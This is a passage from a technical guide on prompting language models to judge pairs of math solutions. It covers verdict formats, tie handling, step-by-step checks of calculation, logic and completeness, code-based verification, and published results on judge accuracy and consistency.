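| Right, wrong | A | A | Correct, incorrect | 10, 1 |
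| Wrong, right | B | B | Incorrect, correct | 1, 10 |
| Wrong, wrong | A or B | Tie | Incorrect, incorrect | 1, 1 |

A **forced choice** loses the most information. The output "A" is compatible with three of the four rows, so it doesn't show that A is right. When both solutions are right or both are wrong, the judge has to choose on some other ground, such as style, and readers can't tell this from the verdict. One prompt in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* forbids the judge to say that both or neither are good. A forced choice makes sense if exactly one solution is known to be right, as in a test set built that way, or if someone needs a winner regardless.

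Allowing a tie separates the pairs with a clear winner from the rest, but a tie doesn't show whether both solutions are right or both are wrong. The difference matters in the PairJudge tournament, which advances one of the two at random if both are right and eliminates both if both are wrong.

Judges also use the tie option less than people do. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), twelve models compared answers to general requests in seven languages. In 8.9 percent of comparisons, the five best judges all agreed on a verdict that differed from the human annotator's. In 57 percent of those cases, the judges preferred one answer where the annotator saw a tie. These were not math problems, and annotators may call a tie when they can't tell which answer is better. But a judge that rarely calls ties will also pick winners between two wrong solutions.

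Scoring each answer separately and then comparing the scores can produce too many ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of chat answers. When the model scored each answer alone from 0 to 100, 59.8 percent of the pairs tied. When it saw both answers and could reply A, B or tie, 3.9 percent tied. On 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied but the reference ratings did not. The model nearly always picked a winner in these pairs when it saw both answers, and 78.5 percent of those picks agreed with the reference ratings.

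A finer scale would not have solved the problem of ties, because GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available scores. In an example from Landesberg, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives them all the same top score. A random pick among them has an expected quality of about 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best answer.

In the PairJudge template, the judge labels each solution correct or incorrect independently, which distinguishes all four possible combinations. The template's note that both responses may be right or wrong should accompany this format, since a judge that expects exactly one winner would use only two of the combinations. In Liu and colleagues' tournament, a "both correct" verdict always means that either the judge has made a mistake or the program failed to recognize that the two answers are equivalent.

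Labels don't show how certain the judge is, and they don't rank two correct solutions. Zimmer and colleagues' audit allows a third label, "Unclear", for reasoning too incomplete or ambiguous to evaluate. This label is useful if someone will look at the unclear cases, but a program that has to act on every verdict also needs a rule for them.

**Two ratings.** Singh and colleagues chose ratings in order to keep the degree. Besides its ends and midpoint, their scale defines 8 as very likely correct and 3 as likely incorrect. The higher rating wins, and the comparison counts in proportion to the gap:

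w = max( |r_A − r_B| / 9, 0.1 )

Here r_A and r_B are the two ratings and w is the weight of the comparison. Ratings of 9 and 2 give a weight of 0.78, while 6 and 5 give 0.11, so the confident verdict counts about seven times as much as the marginal one.

But this formula uses only the gap between the two ratings, so two 10s and two 1s both produce a tie with weight 0.1. The ranking therefore loses the judge's distinction between "both right" and "both wrong", and anyone who wants to know whether the winner is likely to be correct has to look at the ratings themselves. Using ratings as labels also requires a cut-off, and it isn't obvious whether a solution rated 6 should pass.

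The prompt can also get the degree by asking for a probability. Landesberg asked GPT-5 how likely A was to be better, and compared the probability it stated with the one it assigned to the verdict token. The stated probabilities differed from the actual success rate by 0.12 on average, and the token probabilities by 0.27. This test also used chat answers, and nobody has shown that the result carries over to mathematics.

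Two labels, one for each solution, are the best default for most purposes. They are easy to check against an answer key, and a program can derive a winner or a tie from them. Ratings are worth the extra work when each solution appears in several comparisons and you need to combine the results.

### One question or several criteria

Zhou and colleagues ask the judge only which response is better. A prompt in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) is similarly general, asking the judge to evaluate the "quality" of two answers to MATH-500 problems and reply A, B or tie. Neither wording specifies which standard applies. A judge asked about "quality" could prefer either a correct but terse solution or a wrong one with a careful explanation.

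The PairJudge template names three things to check in each step. Guan and Du's results support being specific, since named criteria improved accuracy more than pairing did. But the criteria have to fit the standard being applied. Zimmer and colleagues list clear structure, rigor, quality of explanation and completeness, which suit pairs in which both answers are already known to be right. In a prompt about answer correctness, the criteria of clear structure and quality of explanation would reward presentation.

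The judge can apply several criteria in one call or in a separate call for each. The PairJudge template uses one call. The prompt in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* also uses one call, but divides the work among imaginary roles. One role checks validity line by line, another checks whether each proof establishes the whole result, advocates defend the solutions, and a chief evaluator gives the verdict. Guan and Du use a separate call for each criterion.

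Mikhailov and colleagues compared judging their five criteria in one call with using a separate call for each. Separate calls lowered macro-F1 by just 0.2 points when the judges gave only verdicts, but by 3.0 points when they also wrote reasons. This is compatible with Guan and Du's result because they count the five answers as votes on a single question, while Mikhailov and colleagues scored every criterion against its own human label. For a math judge that writes out its checks, one call is a sensible start because it costs a fifth as much as five.

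### Length limits and readable output

If the verdict comes after the checks, the judge may run out of tokens before giving it. Zhou and colleagues tell the judge to keep its analysis under 500 words so that the verdict fits. That is enough to say which of two solutions is better, but it leaves little room for checking steps, since two solutions of 20 steps each get about 12 words per step. If the prompt requires a check of every step, it's better to raise the token limit. *SLMJury* sets a limit of 8,192 tokens for its prompt that puts the reasons before the verdict, even though the judge only makes one short comparison with a known answer.

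The prompt should specify the exact form of the verdict, because a program has to find it in the judge's output. The PairJudge template encloses each label in a tag that names the response it belongs to. Singh and colleagues do the same with their ratings and forbid any text after the tags. Other prompts mark the verdict with notation that also occurs in mathematics. Zhou and colleagues have the judge put its verdict in a LaTeX box, which many solutions also use for their final answers. The MATH-500 prompt in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* uses double dollar signs, which enclose formulas in LaTeX. If the judge quotes a solution, a program that reads the first box or formula may pick up an answer such as 42 instead of the verdict. The program should read the last box or formula, or the prompt should use a mark that no solution contains.

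In Mikhailov and colleagues' main test, only 76.9 percent of the judges' outputs followed the requested format exactly. A more tolerant program recovered 90.5 percent of the verdicts. Most of the loss came from small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave a readable verdict at least 99.9 percent of the time, while the three weakest judges did so 63 to 74 percent of the time.

Long prompts give the judge more instructions to follow. When Liu and colleagues built their training data, Gemini 1.5 Flash labeled both solutions correctly in 1.3 million comparisons. They kept only the 432,000 outputs, a third, that strictly followed the template. They don't report which instructions the model broke, so missing tags may account for only some of the discarded outputs.

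Software can enforce the format of the verdict. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), the judge writes its analysis freely, but the software restricts its output so that it has to end with a judgment line naming the chosen solution. This guarantees a readable verdict, but the verdict may be poorly considered, because a judge that is cut short in the middle of its checks will still name a solution.

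What to do with the remaining unreadable outputs depends on the use:

- For training data, Liu and colleagues' approach of discarding them works, as long as enough examples are left.
- For measuring a judge, they should count as errors, as in Mikhailov and colleagues' scoring. Leaving them out would flatter a judge that breaks down on the hardest problems.
- For choosing a solution, the program should run the comparison again and, if that fails too, record no vote. Recording a tie or a loss would invent a verdict that the judge never gave.

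The same treatment suits readable verdicts that contradict themselves, such as different labels for two identical answers.

### A short template

With the following template, the judge assesses answer correctness without a reference and returns two labels. The template's structure comes from PairJudge RM, and its clear standard comes from Singh and colleagues. No study has tested this exact wording.

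| Line of the prompt | Reason |
|---|---|
| Below are a math problem and two solutions, A and B. Decide for each solution whether its final answer is correct. Style, length and elegance don't count. | Fixes the standard, which words like "better" and "quality" leave open. |
| Copy out the final answer of each solution. If a solution has none, its label is INCORRECT. | Shows where the solutions disagree and covers unfinished ones. |
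| If the answers differ, check whether they are two forms of the same value and whether the problem allows more than one answer. If neither is the case, at most one solution is correct. | Keeps the benefit of PairJudge RM's rule without rejecting equivalent answers. |
| If the answers are the same, both solutions get the same label. | Prevents a contradiction and stops the judge from switching to the reasoning standard. |
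| Check every step of both solutions: the calculations, whether the step follows, and whether anything is missing. Give the evidence on a step before you say whether it holds. | Puts the checks before the verdict, where they can still affect it. |
| Where the solutions first disagree, work out that step yourself. | Directs the effort to the point that decides the case. |
| A faulty step doesn't prove that the final answer is wrong. If you find one, work out the answer another way before you choose the label. | Covers the case that the PairJudge template leaves open. |
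| Both solutions may be correct, and both may be incorrect. | Stops the judge from assuming that there must be one winner. |
| End with these two lines and write nothing after them. VERDICT A: CORRECT or INCORRECT. VERDICT B: CORRECT or INCORRECT. | Lets a program read the labels and keeps all four combinations apart. |
| The problem, solution A and solution B, each between its own start and end marks. | Shows the judge where each text begins and ends. |

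If a reference answer exists, it should appear in the prompt right after the problem, and the judge should compare each extracted answer with it. A prompt for judging the validity of the reasoning instead should open with the question of whether every step is valid, and should omit the lines about identical answers and faulty steps. Under that standard, two solutions with the same answer can deserve different labels, and a single false step is enough to fail a solution.

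## Checking calculations, logic and completeness

When a judge checks the steps of a solution, it has to determine whether the calculations are right, whether each step follows, and whether anything is missing. A solution can pass two of these checks and fail the third. For example, *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects solutions in which two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, reach the right answer to a competition problem through faulty reasoning.

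### Calculations

The basic procedure is to redo every operation. This catches the error 6 × 7 = 48 in a solution to the hexagon problem, but it misses the error in 21 × 6 = 126, which multiplies the wrong quantities correctly.

Substituting the answer back into the problem catches that mistake. A hexagon with a perimeter of 126 inches has sides of 21 inches, so each triangle would have a perimeter of 63 inches instead of the 21 given in the problem. Substitution is quick even when the solution is long, but it tests only the answers that the solution gives. For example, dividing both sides of x² = 5x by x gives x = 5. Substituting 5 confirms that it satisfies the equation but doesn't reveal the other root, 0.

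Small cases are a good test for formulas. In one of the problems that Guo and colleagues use, a station has four passwords and each week picks one at random from the three it didn't use the week before. It uses password A in week 1, and the task is to find the probability that it uses A in week 7. The solution correctly works from week to week and gets 61/243. It then confirms this with a general formula for week n:

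P(n) = 1/4 + (9/4)(−1/3)ⁿ

The formula has a sign error, and the solution drops a minus sign when it substitutes n = 7, so the two mistakes cancel and the result is 61/243 again. A judge that compared only the two results would find that they match. But for week 1 the formula gives −1/2, which can't be a probability.

A wrong formula can also survive small cases, as the 2n pattern in the quiz problem does up to three questions.

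### Logic

To check the logic, the judge tests whether each step follows from what comes before it. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) has a usable definition in its prompt, which counts a step as wrong if the judge can't justify it from the problem and the earlier verified steps alone. When a step relies on a theorem or rule, the judge also has to check that its conditions hold. For example, dividing by x requires that x isn't 0, so checking that condition catches the lost root that substitution missed.

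Another problem from Guo and colleagues shows an error that only the logic check finds. A function f has f(0) = 1008, and for every x it satisfies two conditions:

- f(x + 4) − f(x) is at most 2(x + 1);
- f(x + 12) − f(x) is at least 6(x + 5).

The task is to find f(2016)/2016. The solution assumes that f is quadratic, finds f(x) = x²/4 − x/2 + 1008, and gets the correct answer, 504. Its calculations are right, and this function satisfies both conditions. But the problem doesn't require f to be quadratic, and the solution hasn't shown that other functions satisfying the conditions give the same answer.

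There is a short, valid argument. Applying the first condition three times shows that f(x + 12) − f(x) is at most 2(x + 1) + 2(x + 5) + 2(x + 9), which equals 6(x + 5). The difference is also at least 6(x + 5) by the second condition, so it is exactly 6(x + 5). Adding the 168 increases over 12-unit steps from 0 to 2016 to 1008 gives 1,016,064, and dividing by 2016 gives 504.

The logic check can only examine steps that are written down. If a solution leaves out a case but all its statements are true and well supported, every step passes even though the solution is incomplete.

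The prompt should also specify whether correct reasoning from a wrong result counts as an error. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5.5 to find the earliest error in a solution, given a reference solution. Its prompt doesn't count valid reasoning from an earlier wrong result as an error, nor a valid method that differs from the reference. Under this rule, if a solution writes 6 × 7 = 48 and then halves 48 to get 24, only the multiplication is wrong. Under the definition in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, the halving is also an error because it relies on an unverified 48. The two rules identify the same first error, but they give different counts of correct steps.

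### Completeness

To check completeness, the judge lists the cases that the problem allows and looks for each one in the solution. One problem in the collection is to find all non-negative integers m and n with (2ⁿ − 1)(3ⁿ − 1) = m². The solution covers n from 0 to 6, looks at 8 and 10, and concludes that m = n = 0 is the only possibility. That answer is correct, but the solution does not rule out n = 7 or any n above 10.

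The judge also has to compare the final answer with the question. A solution may find the larger root when the problem asks for the sum of the roots, or answer in inches when the problem asks for feet.

Checking that a proof covers every case does not catch an error within a case. For example, a proof that treats even and odd n separately covers every integer, but it can still contain a false step in the part about even n.

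### The circle problem worked in full

The HMMT problem from *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* is a good exercise because its two solutions agree on almost everything. The numbers 1 to 7 are arranged around a circle so that no two neighbors have a product above 20, and rotations and reflections count as different arrangements.

1. Six pairs have a product above 20: 3 × 7 = 21, 4 × 6 = 24, 4 × 7 = 28, 5 × 6 = 30, 5 × 7 = 35 and 6 × 7 = 42.
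2. Four of these pairs contain 7, and they rule out 3, 4, 5 and 6 as its neighbors. So 7 stands between 1 and 2, which can go on either side of it. That makes 2 placements.
3. The numbers 3, 4, 5 and 6 fill the other four places, which form a row. If 6 stood inside the row, it would have two neighbors out of 3, 4 and 5, and at least one of them would be 4 or 5, which isn't allowed. So 6 stands at an end of the row with 3 beside it. The numbers 4 and 5 can take the last two places in either order, since 4 × 5 is exactly 20. The possible rows are 6-3-4-5, 6-3-5-4, 5-4-3-6 and 4-5-3-6, which makes 4 orders.
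4. With 7 in a fixed place, there are 2 × 4 = 8 arrangements.
5. There are 7 places where 7 could stand, so the total is 7 × 8 = 56.

The solution with the answer 8 stops after the fourth step. Its arithmetic and its statements about which numbers can be neighbors are correct, but it is incomplete because it counts only the arrangements with 7 in one place, and the problem requires all of them.

A small case shows the mistake. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to arrange the numbers 1, 2 and 3 around a circle if rotations and reflections count as different, and every product is well below 20. Fixing the position of the 3 and counting the arrangements of the other two numbers gives only 2.

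### Tracing the steps or solving afresh

A judge can make these checks by tracing, which means testing each step of the written solution against the steps before it. It can also solve the problem from scratch and compare the results.

Tracing shows where a solution goes wrong, and it works even on problems that the judge couldn't solve. But a judge that follows the solution's steps may also adopt its assumptions. For example, a judge that traces the short solution to the circle problem starts with 7 in a fixed place, as the solution does.

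Tracing takes more computation when the judge checks each step in a separate call, as in ParaStepVerifier, Guo and colleagues' method. In each call, the judge gets the problem and the whole solution, and decides whether one step follows from the steps before it. If a solution has 20 steps of 100 tokens each, the judge reads 20 × 2,000 = 40,000 tokens of solution, compared with 2,000 in a single call. The solutions in their test set averaged only five steps. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, checking the set cost $0.97 step by step and $0.37 with one call per solution. The step-by-step calls took 1.11 hours one after another and 0.51 hours in parallel, compared with 0.40 hours for the single calls.

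Solving the problem independently takes a judge about as much computation as generating one more candidate solution, and the judge can reuse the result for every pair of solutions to the same problem. This approach avoids the candidates' assumptions, but it depends on the judge's ability to solve the problem. Like a reference answer, the result is also of little help in checking whether a candidate's reasoning is valid.

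A model that can solve a problem may still miss a mistake in someone else's solution. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors, even when allowed to peek*, tested six models on wrong solutions with a marked first error. They also trained a classifier to predict when a model would find the error. Whether the model could solve the problem itself accounted for only 1.1 percent of the classifier's total feature importance.

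Some prompts tell the model not to solve the problem again. The one in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) does this and asks for the step where the error originated, even if the error only becomes visible later. It is written for solutions whose final answer is wrong and requires exactly one step number, so it would force a judge to find fault with a correct solution. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* has a variant for answers that are only probably wrong, which lets the model reply 0 if every step is correct.

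A judge can also work backwards from the answer. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to check solutions in both directions. In the forward check, the model breaks the solution into small steps and checks whether each is enough to justify the next. In the backward check, it starts from the final answer and checks whether it meets every condition in the problem and whether the solution has left out a necessary proof. The backward check suits completeness because a judge that starts from "8 arrangements" has to work out what the 8 counts. The model can run Python in both checks.

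In best-of-N selection with 128 solutions per problem, this verifier reached 79.0 percent on MATH-500. Qwen3-4B, the model it was built from, reached 72.4 percent as a judge without the extra training, and the best process reward model in the comparison reached 70.2 percent. On the easier GSM8K, that reward model reached 95.4 percent and the verifier 93.3 percent. The gain on MATH-500 combines the effects of training, code and checking in both directions, so we can't tell from it how much the backward check adds.

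### Finding where two solutions part

A judge with two solutions can focus its checking on the step where they first differ. To find that step, it lists the intermediate results of both solutions and matches the ones that describe the same quantity. It then works out the step itself.

The two solutions to the circle problem agree on the six forbidden pairs and on the neighbors of 7. They then differ: one puts 7 in a fixed place and counts 2 placements, while the other allows 7 places and counts 7 × 2 = 14. Both numbers are correct for what they count, and fixing 7 is a legitimate shortcut if the solution multiplies by 7 at the end. The judge therefore has to follow both solutions past this point to find that the shorter one never multiplies. The solution that answers 56 won on four of the five criteria that Guan and Du apply, and there was no preference on the fifth, which concerns units.

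That was one chosen example, but across the math problems tested, the majority vote went to the correct solution in 83 to 90 percent of matches between a correct and an incorrect solution.

Srivatsa and colleagues provide more direct evidence on alignment. They asked models to find the first error in a wrong solution, given either no other solution, the reference solution, or a corrected version of the wrong solution. The model wrote the corrected version using the reference, changing the wrong solution only as much as necessary so that the two could be compared line by line. The table shows the percentage of wrong solutions for which models identified the step with the first error. The grade-school set has 1,002 wrong solutions and the competition set has 2,077.

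| Model and problems | No comparison | Reference solution | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, grade school | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o, competition | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, grade school | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3 70B, competition | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math, grade school | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math, competition | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

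A second solution helped GPT-4o and Llama, and it usually helped more when it followed the same path as the first. The math-tuned Qwen model did much worse on grade-school problems because its corrections were poor. It often left the original error in place and changed later steps to reach the known answer.

These are older models, and the comparison solution came from a known correct one. In a pair of candidates, either solution may be wrong, so the gain from aligning them is probably smaller. Alignment also requires the solutions to use similar methods. If one sets up an equation and the other counts cases, they may share nothing except the final answer, and the judge has to check both in full.

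Alignment fails when both solutions make the same mistake before they diverge. Suppose both solutions to the circle problem overlook that 4 × 6 is more than 20. They then rule out only 5 as a neighbor of 6, and count 12 possible orders for the row of 3, 4, 5 and 6 instead of the correct 4. One solution answers 2 × 12 = 24, and the other also multiplies by 7 for rotations and answers 168. A judge that checks only where the solutions differ will correctly decide that rotations count, but will wrongly accept 168.

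The judge therefore has to check the shared steps as well, but only once, since they are the same in both solutions. For a problem like this one, that means recomputing the list of forbidden pairs before looking at the rotations.

### How well models find the first wrong step

It is easy to mistake the step where an error becomes visible for the step where it starts. In one problem from Guo and colleagues, the bisector of angle A in triangle ABC meets BC at D, and the perpendicular from B to the bisector meets it at E. Given AB = 5, BE = 4 and AE = 3, the task is to find ED × (AC + AB)/(AC − AB). The solution sets AC = x, arrives at 5(x − 3)/(x − 5), and equates this expression to 3, which is the correct answer.

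Guo and colleagues attribute the failure to this last simplification, which is false, since x = 10 gives 7. But the first error comes earlier. The solution places B at (3, 4), then uses 0 instead of 4 for B's second coordinate when it calculates D. With 4, the expression simplifies to exactly 3. If a description written by experts can identify a later error instead of the first one, exact scores for models call for some caution too.

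Guo and colleagues tested ParaStepVerifier on 204 problems, with expert labels for whether the reasoning was valid. They measured the F1 score for spotting invalid solutions, which combines the share of rejections that were justified with the share of invalid solutions that the judge rejected. They varied whether the judge checked the whole solution or one step at a time, and whether the prompt listed typical errors. The list covers guessing from examples, unsystematic trial and error, circular reasoning, misuse of inequalities and other logical fallacies. The table gives F1 in percent.

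| Judge | Whole solution | Single steps | Whole solution, error list | Single steps, error list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 57.6 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 68.6 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 71.6 | 77.1 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 83.4 |

Combining the list of errors with step-by-step checking worked best for every judge. For three of the four judges, the list helped more than checking step by step, and it adds little to the cost. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, step-by-step checking added only 0.6 points when the prompt already included the list.

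The scores overstate how well the judges perform. On the 146 problems with a final answer, the experts found valid reasoning in only 39.7 percent of solutions. A judge that rejected every solution would reach an F1 of about 75 on those problems, and several of the judges in the table did no better. The differences between prompts are more informative than the absolute scores.

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 200 university-level proofs and 350 olympiad proofs in algebra and number theory. The judge had to say that the proof was correct or identify the first wrong step. In the table, "exact" is the percentage of fully correct replies, and "valid or not" measures only whether the judge told correct proofs from incorrect ones.

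| Judge | Olympiad, exact | Olympiad, valid or not | University, exact | University, valid or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 87.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.7 | 89.1 | 64.5 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9 | 82.9 | 70.0 | 77.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 57.7 | 78.6 | 66.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.7 | 76.0 | 61.0 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 48.0 | 71.1 | 72.0 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with FaithSieve | 81.4 | 93.7 | 84.5 | 92.5 |

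On the olympiad proofs, GPT-5.4 judged validity correctly 16 points more often than it gave a fully correct reply. In the cases that make up this gap, it correctly rejected the proof but identified the wrong step as the error. Such a reply is enough to reject a solution, but not to tell a student or a model what to fix. GPT-4o wrote all the proofs, and the errors of stronger models may be harder to find.

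### Checks that run code

A program does arithmetic more reliably than a language model, so several judges write code for their checks. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a generative process reward model. For each step of a solution, the model writes an analysis and then a Python script to test the step, reads the script's output, and answers yes or no. The step's score is the probability of "Yes".

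The version with 7 billion parameters reached an F1 of 75.2 on ProcessBench, a set of math solutions in which the first error, if any, is marked. That score used one check per step, and averaging eight checks raised it to 80.5. A model trained on the same data to answer only yes or no, without analysis or code, reached 60.0.

Most of that gain came from the written analysis. With eight checks per step, the full model reached 79.3 when it wrote only the analysis, 66.5 when it used only code, and 80.5 with both. So running code added about one point to a judge that already reasoned in words. Code might add more on harder calculations, but these figures don't support using it in place of the logic check.

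Code also tests only what the judge writes it to test. A script that multiplies 21 by 6 confirms the wrong answer to the hexagon problem. For the circle problem, a script can go through all 5,040 arrangements of seven numbers and count the 56 that qualify. If the judge uses the shortcut and fixes 7 in the first place, the script goes through only 720 arrangements and confirms the shortcut's answer of 8.

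FaithSieve splits a proof into small inferences and turns the suspicious ones into explicit claims, such as that the rewriting in a calculation is valid or that a division into cases covers every possibility. The program SymPy checks purely numerical claims. For the others, the judge writes a statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and tries to prove either the claim or its negation. If it runs out of time, it treats the result as inconclusive, not as an error.

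FaithSieve uses a Lean result only after checking that the formal statement means the same as the original claim. A translation can drop an assumption or reverse an implication, and Lean will then prove a claim that differs from the one in the solution. When Wang and colleagues relaxed this check, GPT-5.4's exact score on the olympiad proofs fell from 81.4 to 70.9 percent, slightly below the 72.3 percent it reached without tools.

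Splitting the proof into small inferences mattered even more. Without this, the score fell to 60.9 percent. A prover can often get from the start of a long step to its end by a different route from the solution's, which shows that the conclusion is true but not that the solution's argument for it is valid.

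## Asking for neutral checks before any conclusion

In each step check, the PairJudge template requires the judge to examine the step neutrally, set out evidence, and only then say whether the step is right. The judge may not open by approving or rejecting the step. Liu and colleagues give "This step is incorrect because" as an example of a forbidden opening. The judge likewise gives its two labels for the whole solutions only after it has checked every step of both.

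### Why the order could matter

Liu and colleagues don't explain the rule, but a likely reason is that each word a model writes depends on the words before it. In its training text, "This step is incorrect because" is nearly always followed by a description of a fault, so a model that has written those words will most likely describe a fault even if the step has none. Similarly, a model that has written "This step is correct because" will most likely defend the step even if it is wrong.

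Here are two possible checks of the wrong solution to the hexagon problem, one in each order.

| Order | Check of the step 21 × 6 = 126 |
|---|---|
| Verdict first | This step is correct because the hexagon consists of six equilateral triangles, each triangle has a perimeter of 21 inches, and 21 × 6 = 126. |
| Evidence first | The step adds up the perimeters of six triangles, which counts 6 × 3 = 18 sides. Only 6 of those sides lie on the edge of the hexagon. Each is 21 ÷ 3 = 7 inches long, so the perimeter is 6 × 7 = 42. The step is incorrect. |

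Every reason in the first check is true, but together they don't establish the conclusion. Once the judge had written "correct", it could complete the check with statements that only sound like support, and this step provides several. A check that starts with a verdict can start with the right one, but if the verdict is wrong, the evidence comes too late to change it.

Checking before concluding doesn't guarantee a good check. A judge could write that the triangle's perimeter is 21, that 21 × 6 is 126, and that the step is therefore correct. The judge would have followed the rule and still missed the error. The rule delays the conclusion until the judge has gathered evidence, but it doesn't specify which evidence to gather.

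A little probability shows what the order can change. Let x be the problem and the solutions, e the evidence that the judge writes about a step, and v its verdict on that step. The probability of a particular check is then one of these products:

Verdict first: P(v | x) × P(e | x, v)

Evidence first: P(e | x) × P(v | x, e)

For an ideally coherent judge, the two products would be equal, so the order would make no difference. The probability it gives "correct" before writing anything would already equal the average of the probabilities it would give after each check it might write. A language model does only limited computation before each word, so it can't be expected to work out that average in advance.

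Suppose a judge at first gives "correct" a probability of 0.7 because the multiplication is right, but lowers it to 0.1 after counting the sides. Suppose also that it counts the sides in nine out of ten checks and stays at 0.7 in the tenth. The judge passes the wrong step 70 percent of the time if it gives its verdict before checking, but 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 16 percent of the time if it checks first. These numbers are invented, and the real gap could be much smaller.

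The paper's hexagon example is less strict than its template about checking before concluding. The judge calls the wrong step incorrect before giving the reason. It also declares the first solution correct before it starts on the second. Since the two answers differ, accepting 42 already implies that 126 is wrong. The example is probably abbreviated to fit a figure, but it shows that a pairwise judge can reach a conclusion too early both within a step and between solutions.

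The argument for the rule depends on three claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The first is that a judge does better when it writes its reasons before its final verdict. The second is that gathering evidence before stating a preference protects a judge from irrelevant influences. The third, the only one specific to PairJudge's rule, is that neutral checks help at each individual step.

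### Reasons before the final verdict

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with and without written reasons. Thirteen models judged answers to 650 questions, some mathematical. Each question had six answers, which makes 15 pairs, and the judges saw every pair in both orders. In the main experiment, they gave their reasons before answering A, B or tie. In a follow-up, they gave only the verdict.

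Inconsistency was the share of pairs for which the verdict did not reverse when the two answers swapped places. The easy pairs came from six models of very different strength. The hard pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, so the answers were much closer in quality. The table shows inconsistency on the math questions, in percent, for eight of the thirteen judges.

| Judge | Easy, with reasons | Easy, verdict only | Hard, with reasons | Hard, verdict only |
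|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.0 | 7.1 | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 10.4 | 13.2 | 28.7 | 19.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 27.6 | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7 | 19.4 | 49.0 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 | 16.6 | 37.6 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 12.3 | 19.0 | 33.7 | 63.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.7 | 32.3 | 29.2 | 55.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.0 | 40.6 | 65.3 | 70.6 |

On the easy math pairs, twelve of the thirteen judges became less consistent without reasons. On the hard pairs, only four did, and the other nine became more consistent.

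Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models need to write reasons and that some of the strongest can do without them. The largest losses did fall on smaller or older models, but there were exceptions. Over all subjects, Qwen3-30B was more consistent than DeepSeek-V3 on hard pairs when both wrote reasons, although the paper treats Qwen3-30B as a weaker model and DeepSeek-V3 as a top one. The much smaller Qwen3-4B was inconsistent about as often with written reasons (38.8 percent) as without them (38.6 percent).

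A judge can be consistent without being accurate. One that called every pair a tie, or always chose the longer answer, would be perfectly consistent. The gains on hard pairs may therefore come from cruder judging. Across the thirteen models, Feng and colleagues found that the more consistent judges were usually more accurate too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 on one benchmark. But that result compares different models, and it doesn't show that changing the prompt to make one model more consistent also makes it more accurate.

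*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models as judges, with and without their "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The judges chose between two responses from RewardBench, a benchmark with known preferences, and saw each pair in both orders. Thinking raised average accuracy by about 10 points at all three sizes. The table shows percent accuracy on the benchmark's reasoning category (math and code) and the computation used with thinking relative to without it.

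| Judge | Without thinking | With thinking | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.5 | 70.3 | 4.3 times |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.8 | 86.9 | 2.9 times |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.1 | 96.1 | 2.5 times |

No other aid helped nearly as much. Without thinking, Qwen3-4B reached 85.7 percent on the same category when the prompt included a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 79.2 percent with seven worked examples, and 78.5 percent with a rubric. Combining three judgments gave 77.8 percent. The seven examples also took 8.7 times the computation, far more than thinking did.

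However, the paper's estimates of computation imply that the judges without thinking also wrote more than a verdict, so this experiment doesn't compare giving reasons with giving only a verdict. For the smallest model, writing the output in this category took about 11 percent as much computation as reading the prompt, and for the other two it took about 30 percent. A single-letter reply would take almost none. The gain therefore comes from using long reasoning instead of a short reply, and the sentences in the visible reply may have been in the same order in both modes.

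The benefit of reasoning depends on the task. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two modes on three benchmarks, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Reasoning helped most in math and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes made the judgments worse. Larger models also had less room to improve, because they were more often right without reasoning.

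Zhang and colleagues infer from individual cases that reasoning helps when a correct judgment requires explicit verification, adds nothing when the better answer is obvious, and does harm when the judge brings in irrelevant considerations. Checking a math solution requires explicit verification, so reasoning should help, but it would do harm if the judge started discussing elegance when asked about the answer's correctness.

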